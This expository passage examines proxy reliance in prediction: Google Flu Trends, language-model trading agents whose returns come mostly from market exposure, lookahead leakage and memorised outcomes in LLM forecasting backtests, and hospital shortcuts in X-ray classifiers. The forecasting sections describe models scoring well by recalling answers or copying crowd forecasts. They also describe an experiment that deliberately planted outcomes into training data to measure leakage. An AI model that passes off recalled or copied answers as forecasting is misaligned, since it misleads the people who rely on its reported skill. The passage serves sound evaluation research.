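Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but usually with a delay of about two weeks. Google's developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best.

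With so many candidates, some terms would match by luck, but if the data points were independent, the best of 50 million random series would have an expected correlation of only about 0.16 with the CDC figures. The larger problem was that flu is seasonal, and so are many other things. If flu and an unrelated search term both follow smooth yearly cycles, with peaks two weeks apart, their correlation is cos(2π × 2/52), or about 0.97. More weeks of data would not lower it as long as both cycles continued.

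The developers noticed the problem because searches about high school basketball matched the flu data well, and they removed such terms by hand. They could see that basketball was irrelevant, but a term that concerns illness and also rises in winter is harder to judge. In 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza caused a pandemic outside the normal flu season, and the original model missed it completely. Its search terms had tracked winter as well as flu, and this was the first time the two did not coincide.

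Google updated the model that year, but it later overestimated flu instead. *The Parable of Google Flu* (David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani, 2014) begins with a February 2013 report that Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The estimates had also been more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season, and they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011.

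The researchers compared Flu Trends with a simple model that used the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. They also combined Flu Trends with the CDC figures and corrected for recent errors.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Relative to delayed CDC data |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | 1.56 |
| Delayed CDC data and season | 0.311 | 1.00 |
| Both sources combined | 0.232 | 0.75 |

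Flu Trends had errors 56% larger than a model that used no search data. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu. But a model that combined Flu Trends with the CDC data was 25% more accurate than the CDC data alone, so the searches did contain useful information. The developers' mistake was to replace the CDC data with searches instead of using both. Flu Trends' errors were also predictable, because an overestimate one week tended to be followed by another the next. Regular recalibration against the CDC reports would have removed part of these errors.

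It is less certain why the searches became misleading. One winter's news coverage cannot explain more than two years of overestimates, although a common explanation was that it had frightened healthy people into searching for flu. The researchers suspected Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase the number of flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold moved closely with the errors. But Google had never published the 45 terms in the model, so outsiders could not test the explanation directly.

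If the explanation is right, the company that relied on the proxy also ended the conditions under which the proxy worked. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers later that year, Lazer and his co-authors stressed that forecasts from large online datasets need not have such faults.

### Market exposure taken for skill

A trading strategy can depend on one signal even if that signal is not among the model's inputs. A portfolio that holds stocks gains when the market rises, whatever reasons the model gave for buying them. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested how much of the return of language-model agents comes from this exposure to the market, known in finance as "beta". These agents are programs that send prices and news to a language model and carry out the trades it chooses.

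Wang's backtest, rta-bench-1, covers the rising US market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Agents can trade 56 large US stocks and hold at most ten at once. In the main study, they cannot borrow or bet on falling prices. After every fifth trading day, the model receives prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and recent headlines. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs.

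Each period has a named version and a blind version, which hides the companies' names and the dates. To check for look-ahead, the software repeats a run with random prices and headlines after a chosen day and confirms that the model's inputs up to that day stay the same. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. It caught all of them, but only after Wang moved the chosen days to ones when the agent made a decision.

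The analysis separates exposure from alpha with a regression on four factors:

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's return on day $t$ above that of short-term government debt, and $M_t$ is the same for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. $S_t$ and $G_t$ are the returns of small companies and growth stocks above SPY's, and $W_t$ is the return of recent winners above that of recent losers. The coefficients $\beta$ are the agent's exposures to these factors, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unexplained daily variation.

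Wang tested six models from four companies in 91 runs. The table gives the average return in the blind runs, with annual alpha in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 (+3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | +0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | +13.7 (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | +16.9 (−2.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 (+1.8) | +0.4 (−0.5) | +25.4 (+3.6) |
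| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 (−3.2) | +1.4 (0.0) | +7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (+2.7) | +10.6 (+7.7) |
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

In 2022 every model lost much less than the market or even made money, but the agents held on average only 44% of their money in stocks that year. Anyone who had kept half of their savings in cash would also have avoided about half of the loss. The same caution cost the agents money in 2026. In 2020 they held 69% in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

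None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single run, because with a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, an alpha had to be about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive skill on average was probably very small.

In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. This figure is based on the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. For example, if market exposure contributed +6 points and alpha −2, the total return would be 4 points, but exposure would account for 6/8, or 75%. The share of daily variation that the factors explain is a separate measure, and its median was 66%.

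Wang also examined individual trades, since a year of returns is a small sample but a run can contain hundreds of decisions. For each decision, Wang compared the agent's choice with random stocks from the same sector on the same day and recorded its percentile rank. The average percentile across runs was 54, compared with 50 expected by chance. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so 54 is well within what chance could produce. The stocks the agents sold beat SPY by an average of 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

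### What the headlines contributed

The agents chose stocks largely by a news score, although their returns came mostly from market exposure. The software calculated each stock's score from the tone of its headlines. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with a higher score. Yet the score was almost uncorrelated with the stock's return relative to SPY over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004).

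Wang tested the value of the headlines by rerunning GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without them and comparing 18 pairs of runs. Removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 percentage points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). Neither change made the individual trades measurably worse. The headlines' value was too small to measure in these runs, but the intervals are wide enough that the benefit could still be a few points.

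A backtest's timing assumptions can make trading on company news look profitable. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after the opposite news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one day's close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. When the backtest made each headline available only after its publication time and traded from the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

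The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Matching by date let the rule buy at the closing price before the news existed, an error called look-ahead. Those trades earned 103 basis points each, so the other 266 trades in the date-matched version must have lost about 15 basis points on average. A developer can remove look-ahead by correcting the timestamps and the trading price, but a reliance on market exposure remains after both corrections.

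Wang also tested whether the models had memorized stock moves from the periods they traded in. The test gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and prompted it for the moves of named stocks over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and 75% had the right direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also memorized much of 2022, while Llama 3.2 3B showed no sign of having done so.

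This memory did not visibly improve trading. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the companies' names did not make its forecasts more accurate. Across all models, the named run had higher market exposure than the blind run in 38 of 43 pairs, and named runs returned 1.3 points more on average. Memorised outcomes can still distort other tests of forecasting, and a different prompt might have led the models to use what they remembered.

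Changing the prompt did affect how much the agents invested. In a smaller study with GPT-5.6 Luna, a prompt with four rules about risk reduced the share held in stocks by 28 percentage points. The rules raised the return by 12.6 points in 2022 compared with the ordinary prompt, but lowered it by 25.5 points in 2020. A developer who had backtested only on 2022 would have concluded that the rules made the agent better at trading.

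### How far the trading result applies

Wang, the study's only author, also wrote the software it evaluates. The models range from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. The models made each decision in a single call, without tools, long-term memory or private data. The three Claude models had only one random seed per period. This matters because two runs that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

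The choice of stocks also affects the results. The 56 companies are among the largest today, so a backtest that starts in 2020 excludes companies that later declined. Holding all 56 equally would have returned 40.1% that year, far more than SPY. This should have made it easier for the agents to beat SPY, so it cannot explain their lack of alpha. Wang also compares the models with a simple trend-following rule, which outperformed all of them in 2026 and 2020. That comparison is harder to interpret because the rule's 67.4% return in 2020 also benefited from the choice of stocks.

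Other researchers have found that language models can extract useful information from news. Wang cites a 2026 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which a model's scores for headlines published after its training data ended predicted later price movements. The effect was stronger for small companies, which rta-bench-1 leaves out. In *The New Quant*, Fu (2025) reviews more than fifty studies and concludes that language models' readings of news and company reports can predict returns in some settings, although the tests often don't meet the standards that trading requires. Fu recommends comparing such signals with naive forecasts, factor models and trend rules.

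Wang's own data suggest that both findings could be true, because a model can detect real information in the news without earning alpha from it. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines directly, its ratings had a small but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But trading on the ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points for each purchase or sale would have cancelled the gain.

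For many published results on trading agents, readers cannot make this distinction. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that developers had tested with simulated or real trades. Only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, 48 reported controls for companies that had dropped out of the market, and 47 reported transaction costs.

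## Are language model forecasters predicting, or recalling and copying the answer?

Splitting the data by time does not guarantee a fair backtest if the system uses a language model, because the split covers only the data that the developers handle. The language model was already trained on text that another company collected, often up to a date well after the test period. For example, a model trained on text up to 2023 may recall what happened in 2020.

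On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up about 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the closing price had risen or fallen. The model, whose training text ends in December 2023, put a probability of about 0.9999 on a rise. If a backtest showed this model the loan headline and asked for a forecast, a researcher could easily mistake memory for an understanding of the news.

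A remembered outcome is leakage, because nobody could have known it on the date of the forecast. Relying on it is a shortcut that helps only in the backtest, unlike the café's calendar rule, which keeps working until people's habits change. Other knowledge from training, such as how shares usually react to a large loan, is legitimate if a forecaster could have had it at the time. Remembered outcomes are hard to separate from legitimate knowledge because the model learned both in the same training, and you can't tell from the forecast which one it used.

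### How answers leak into a backtest

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which answers leak. In some cases, a forecaster can work out the answer just from the fact that the question is in the test. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A developer who builds a test in 2025 from questions with known answers can include this one only if the answer is no. A model that can tell when the test was built can therefore infer the answer without remembering her death.

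In a question set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions needed no forecasting, because the answer could be deduced from the fact that the question had already resolved. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". In a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. The effect on the average score is modest. A model with a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and a perfect 0 on a tenth of the set would average 0.18. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the developer could already confirm every possible answer.

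A larger problem is that questions developers generate from old news articles can hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this in October, so the detail suggests the answer is yes. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer helps only partly, because the questions are still oddly specific.

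To measure how well the answers could be guessed from the wording, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions alone. It had no news articles and was too old to have been trained on the test outcomes. On yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news, it was right more than 80% of the time, although the answers were balanced so that always saying yes would score 50%. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, it scored up to 80%. Generating new four-option questions with a better model and better prompts reduced this to 55%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people forecast events, DeBERTa scored only 55% and 59%. A high score on the generated questions is therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability.

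Search tools are another source of leaks. Many forecasting systems look up news, and in a backtest the developer restricts the search to pages from before the forecast date. But publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments can contain later news. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October of that year. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their order, because the search engine ranks them using present-day knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

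Developers can prevent a model from recalling outcomes by testing it only on events after its training cutoff, but the published cutoff is only a guide for users. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a possible meeting in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds news to its standing instructions. But starting from the release date shortens the period that test questions can come from, so there are fewer of them.

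A model can also copy other people's forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, so the crowd's probabilities may be in the training data or the search results. If the model copies them, matching the crowd is not evidence that it can forecast. Copying also works in live use, where the model can't remember the outcome, but it fails on questions that no crowd has considered. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. The developer can then give the model the crowd's forecast, since repeating it doesn't improve the score.

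These problems could let a model score well without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that correcting the problems would lower other researchers' published results.

### Testing whether a forecast uses memory

Gao and colleagues set out to detect whether remembered outcomes enter a forecast. Let $\mu$ be the best forecast from the information available at the time, and let $\varepsilon$ be the surprise, the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. They describe a contaminated forecast as

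$$\hat\mu = \mu + \gamma L \varepsilon ,$$

where $L$ is how much of this outcome the model has memorised and $\gamma$ is how far it uses such memories when it forecasts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The remaining error is $(1-\gamma L)\varepsilon$, so the mean squared error shrinks by the factor $(1-\gamma L)^2$. If $\gamma L$ is 0.5, only a quarter of the error is left.

Memory inflates the score only if both $L$ and $\gamma$ are above zero. GPT-5.6 Luna may have high $L$ and low $\gamma$, since in Wang's rta-bench-1 it recalled many stock moves but did not visibly trade better on them.

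To estimate $L$, the researchers ask the model the question from the Kodak example for each company and date, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". They add the probabilities that the model gives to "up" and "down", and call the sum the *Lookahead Propensity*. In a sample of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, Llama-3.3-70B was almost certain to answer "unknown" for about 42% of the company-days, while the sum was at least 0.95 for about 23%. For 2024, after the model's training data ended, the sum was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

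A confident answer can still be wrong, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the remembered direction predicted the actual return. It did in the half of the sample with the higher sums and not in the other half. They then gave the model the headlines, recorded its reading of each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and estimated

$$r = \varphi F + \eta L + \delta\,(F \times L) + \text{company and date effects} + u .$$

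Here $r$ is the next day's return in percent, $F$ is the model's reading and $u$ is the unexplained part. The main test is whether $\delta$, the coefficient on the interaction term $F \times L$, is positive. If it is, the readings predict returns better for the outcomes that the model remembers.

The estimates were $\varphi = 0.141$ and $\delta = 0.162$, with a t-statistic of 3.64 for $\delta$. A good headline therefore predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher than a neutral one when the model had no recall of the outcome, and 0.30 points higher when it recalled the outcome with certainty. In a second task, predicting companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, $\delta$ was again positive but only just significant (t = 2.01).

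Memory would produce a positive $\delta$, but so could heavy press coverage. Models are more likely to remember days that the press covered heavily, and headlines may move prices more on those days. The company and date effects do not rule this out, because they adjust for average returns, not for how strongly prices respond to news.

The comparison with 2024 should help to separate the explanations, and $\delta$ was no longer significant in that year. But $L$ was so close to zero for every company that the regression had almost nothing from which to estimate $\delta$. The headline readings still predicted returns in 2024, at 0.44 percentage points per step, so memory was not the model's only source of success. The test can indicate whether memory enters the forecasts, but not how much of the score it explains.

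### Adjusting the score

A simpler check is to compare scores before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can suggest leakage where none is possible. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. The likely reason is that a model has better background knowledge of the months just after its training than of later ones.

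They also prove that a developer cannot determine the size of the leak from forecasts and outcomes alone. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without the leak could be anything from 0.15 to 1, however many questions the developer adds. To narrow the range, the developer needs information from outside the backtest. They can look for a sudden jump in the score at a known cutoff date, because background knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops. They can also use a comparable model that cannot have seen any of the answers. Suppose a model does 0.06 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the comparison model does 0.05 better between the same two sets. The estimated leak is 0.01, which the developer subtracts from the advantage.

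Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. This lowers the Brier score by $w(2-w)$ times its honest value, because the score squares the error, as in Gao and colleagues' model. If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A faint memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that perfect recall would give. For a given $w$, the score falls most where the honest forecast was furthest from the outcome.

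To test their estimates, they deliberately leaked answers into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on 95 million tokens of text, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's reports included the outcomes. One report per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Its score didn't improve on questions with no planted reports.

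On leading models, the method found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, measured against forecasts that related models had made in real time. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant jump of 0.034. Five models that had seemed to do better on older questions showed no significant leakage after the adjustment. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10, so they could miss a leak as large as the one from 16 planted reports. They would also miss a leak that inflated scores equally throughout the test window. A poorly matched comparison model can also make a leak appear where there is none, and using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison raised one estimate to 0.055.

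### Checking the date of each claim

The score adjustment does not identify which information leaked. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written explanation into separate claims and use searches to find the earliest date on which each was public. They then estimate each claim's influence from how the prediction score changes when the model sees different subsets of the claims. If $\phi_i$ is the influence of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the claim became public after the forecast date and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

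$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} .$$

With three claims whose influences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a leak in the first alone gives a rate of 60%.

They also built a forecasting system, TimeSPEC, that removes late claims, searches again for earlier evidence, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check. The table gives leakage rates in percent for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs. The forecast score in brackets is 100 × (1 − Brier score), so higher is better.

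| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2 (80.5) | 2.7 (86.8) | 1.0 (83.9) |
| Date-limited search | 13.1 (85.4) | 8.9 (87.8) | 4.7 (84.2) |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8 (83.9) | 1.0 (87.4) | 0.8 (83.9) |

Removing the late claims lowered the search systems' scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points, so most of their average score did not depend on the leaks that the method could detect. Another 827 questions resolved after all three cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Leakage rates on these questions were at most 0.6% without search, but 16.7% to 18.5% with date-limited search. Using only questions that resolve after the cutoff therefore does not prevent leakage through a backtest's search tool.

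The change in score depended heavily on the task. When Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks as of December 2019 for the first months of the pandemic, it scored 0.704 (0.5 means no skill) with only an instruction to respect the date, and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. For US Supreme Court cases, which depend mostly on older law, the two scores were 0.815 and 0.818. For basketball salaries, checked search raised the score from 0.635 to 0.695, and unchecked search raised it to 0.889.

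Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in score between checked and unchecked search to contamination. Some of the gap may also come from valid evidence, because the check is deliberately strict and dates a claim about "2023", for instance, to the last day of that year. The method's main weakness is that it can miss contamination. It examines only what the model writes down, so an outcome memorized by the model that produces the final forecast could still influence that forecast, even if all the stated reasons are correctly dated.

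### Hiding names and dates

Developers can also try to prevent recall by hiding what the data refer to. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), Jeon and Lee removed identifying details from data on S&P 500 companies from 2020 to 2025. They claim only that this stops a model from buying Apple because it recognises the ticker, not that it blocks every leak.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested how well such masking works. Ten leading models received the same masked data as the trading agent for 200 combinations of stock and date, and tried to identify the stock and date in each. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. Both results were close to random guessing.

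Gao and colleagues are more sceptical of masking, and cite earlier work in which it failed to prevent recall. The disagreement may come from what remains visible after masking. A headline about a camera company that borrows money to make drug ingredients identifies Kodak even without the name. A model could also recognise the crash of March 2020 from falling prices without identifying any company. Masking also prevents the model from using knowledge of the company that a real forecaster would have had. Wang's agents earned slightly less with names and dates hidden, which could reflect either less recall of what happened or less background knowledge.

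Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the names in and use a method called FinCAD to reduce the influence of the model's memory. FinCAD runs the model once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and a prompt to recall what happened. It then lowers the probability of words that the recall prompt makes more likely, with a larger reduction when the model seems to have memorised that particular date. In backtests of five small models on 2010–2020, the largest average fall in a model's return was 67.1%. Across eleven models, FinCAD raised the rank correlation between Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. This is a small gain for eleven models, and the uncorrected backtests already ranked them fairly well.

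FinCAD deliberately keeps opinions that do not vary by date, such as the view that Nvidia is a strong company. But that view may come from Nvidia's success after the backtest period, which would make it hindsight too.

### An audit of 91 trading papers

Few researchers use any of these protections. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Henry Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, after preregistering the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 38 deducted no trading costs, 30 used a flat rate, and only 7 estimated costs from data. The median test window was 12 months.

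The test period was known to follow the model's training cutoff in 24 of the 75 papers and known not to in 22. The other 29 did not give enough information to tell. Zhang reports that 50 of the 51 papers in the last two groups, or 98%, had no control for remembered outcomes. This percentage is high partly because those groups exclude papers known to have tested after the cutoff, which is the most common control. Across all 75 papers, 72% had no control. Of the 21 that had one, 14 tested after the cutoff, 6 tested live and 1 used a model whose training text stopped before the test.

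Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies the researchers tried, but 40% gave a count or a corrected result. However, 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count had counted repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds. Only five papers included all three of trading costs, a control for leakage and a number of trials. Zhang also predicted that papers with shorter tests or no trading costs would report higher Sharpe ratios, but too few papers (13) stated a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion to test this.

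The papers come from one curated collection, so the shares may not hold for the whole field. Language models coded the papers, and a script confirmed that every supporting quotation was genuine. A second coding of 18 papers agreed with the first in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the item. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has released the data for others to check.

### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

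The surest way to rule out recall is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus (2026) did this with FutureEval, a benchmark it launched in February. Human forecasters were still ahead then, and Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, which it runs. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen explains that parity means the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.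 The same writer compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, not strict head-to-head tests. The best systems usually come from specialised companies, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

These results show that current systems can forecast well without remembering the answers, but they do not rule out copying, because a live system can look up prediction market prices. Profits from betting against a market are better evidence against copying, since copying its prices would earn nothing. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. The article also mentions a Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and luck may have played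 a large part, since some extreme results are expected among many bettors.

Live tests are slow, so companies still use past questions to improve their systems. According to Hindustan Times, they wipe a system's memory by giving it snapshots of old data. But a snapshot only limits what the system can look up, and does not remove what the language model learned in training. If the questions resolved before the training cutoff, a change that seems to improve forecasting may only make the model better at recalling the answers.

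It is also unclear how far the live results extend to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on these. The article suggests that the models of the time had not fully understood what a conditional question means. A system that relied on copying would have the same weakness, because prediction markets offer few conditional questions.

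## Where else have models relied on a proxy?

A forecaster may have to wait years for the link between a proxy and the outcome to break. In other fields, researchers can break it themselves by testing a model at another hospital, pasting an object onto a different background, or letting a model act on its own predictions.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital that took them

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. A network they trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

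In a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the proxy was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 91% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the negative ones came from NIH. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the images. For a randomly chosen pair of one positive and one negative X-ray, the rule ranks them correctly 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half right. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test data.

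The network did better than this rule, but its pooled score of 0.931 was still a poor measure of how well it could rank patients within one hospital. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, because the proxy has the same value for every patient in a hospital and so can't help to rank them. Its score in Indiana, 0.815, was no lower than these, so the fall from 0.931 does not mean that the network was worse at reading X-rays there.

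To test whether relying on the proxy also hurts performance at a new hospital, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The table shows the networks' AUROC and the AUROC from using only the hospital to predict pneumonia, given each hospital's pneumonia rate.

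| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on held-out data. On the Indiana data, all four networks trained on uneven sets scored below the one trained on an even set. Those scores are imprecise because the Indiana data had only 39 positive X-rays (the 95% interval for the score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). But the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant for every uneven set and absent for the even one.

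To check that the proxy was available, Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

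A model can still rely on a proxy when it is trained and tested in a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

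Covid-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on each of two such datasets. The networks' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

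Heatmaps again highlighted the left and right markers, among other things. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a Covid-positive and a Covid-negative X-ray. The swap raised the network's predicted probability of Covid-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs were unchanged. For the positive X-ray, the probability fell only to about 99%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

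They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at any hospital. If either is linked to the diagnosis everywhere, a model that relies on it will pass the test without detecting disease. A clearer example is the chest drain that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The drain is visible on the X-ray, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still describes it as a typical shortcut. A model that detects drains may score well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. This is close to leakage, because doctors insert the drain after they have found the problem.

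Current medical models still encode which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models that convert tissue images into features for other classifiers. The features from all ten strongly reflected the medical centre, partly because centres stain tissue differently, and they predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer type. The study also traced misclassified cancers to images of other cancers from the same centre, which is evidence that classifiers do use this proxy, not only that they could. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, likewise found that information about the institution led to wrong diagnoses.

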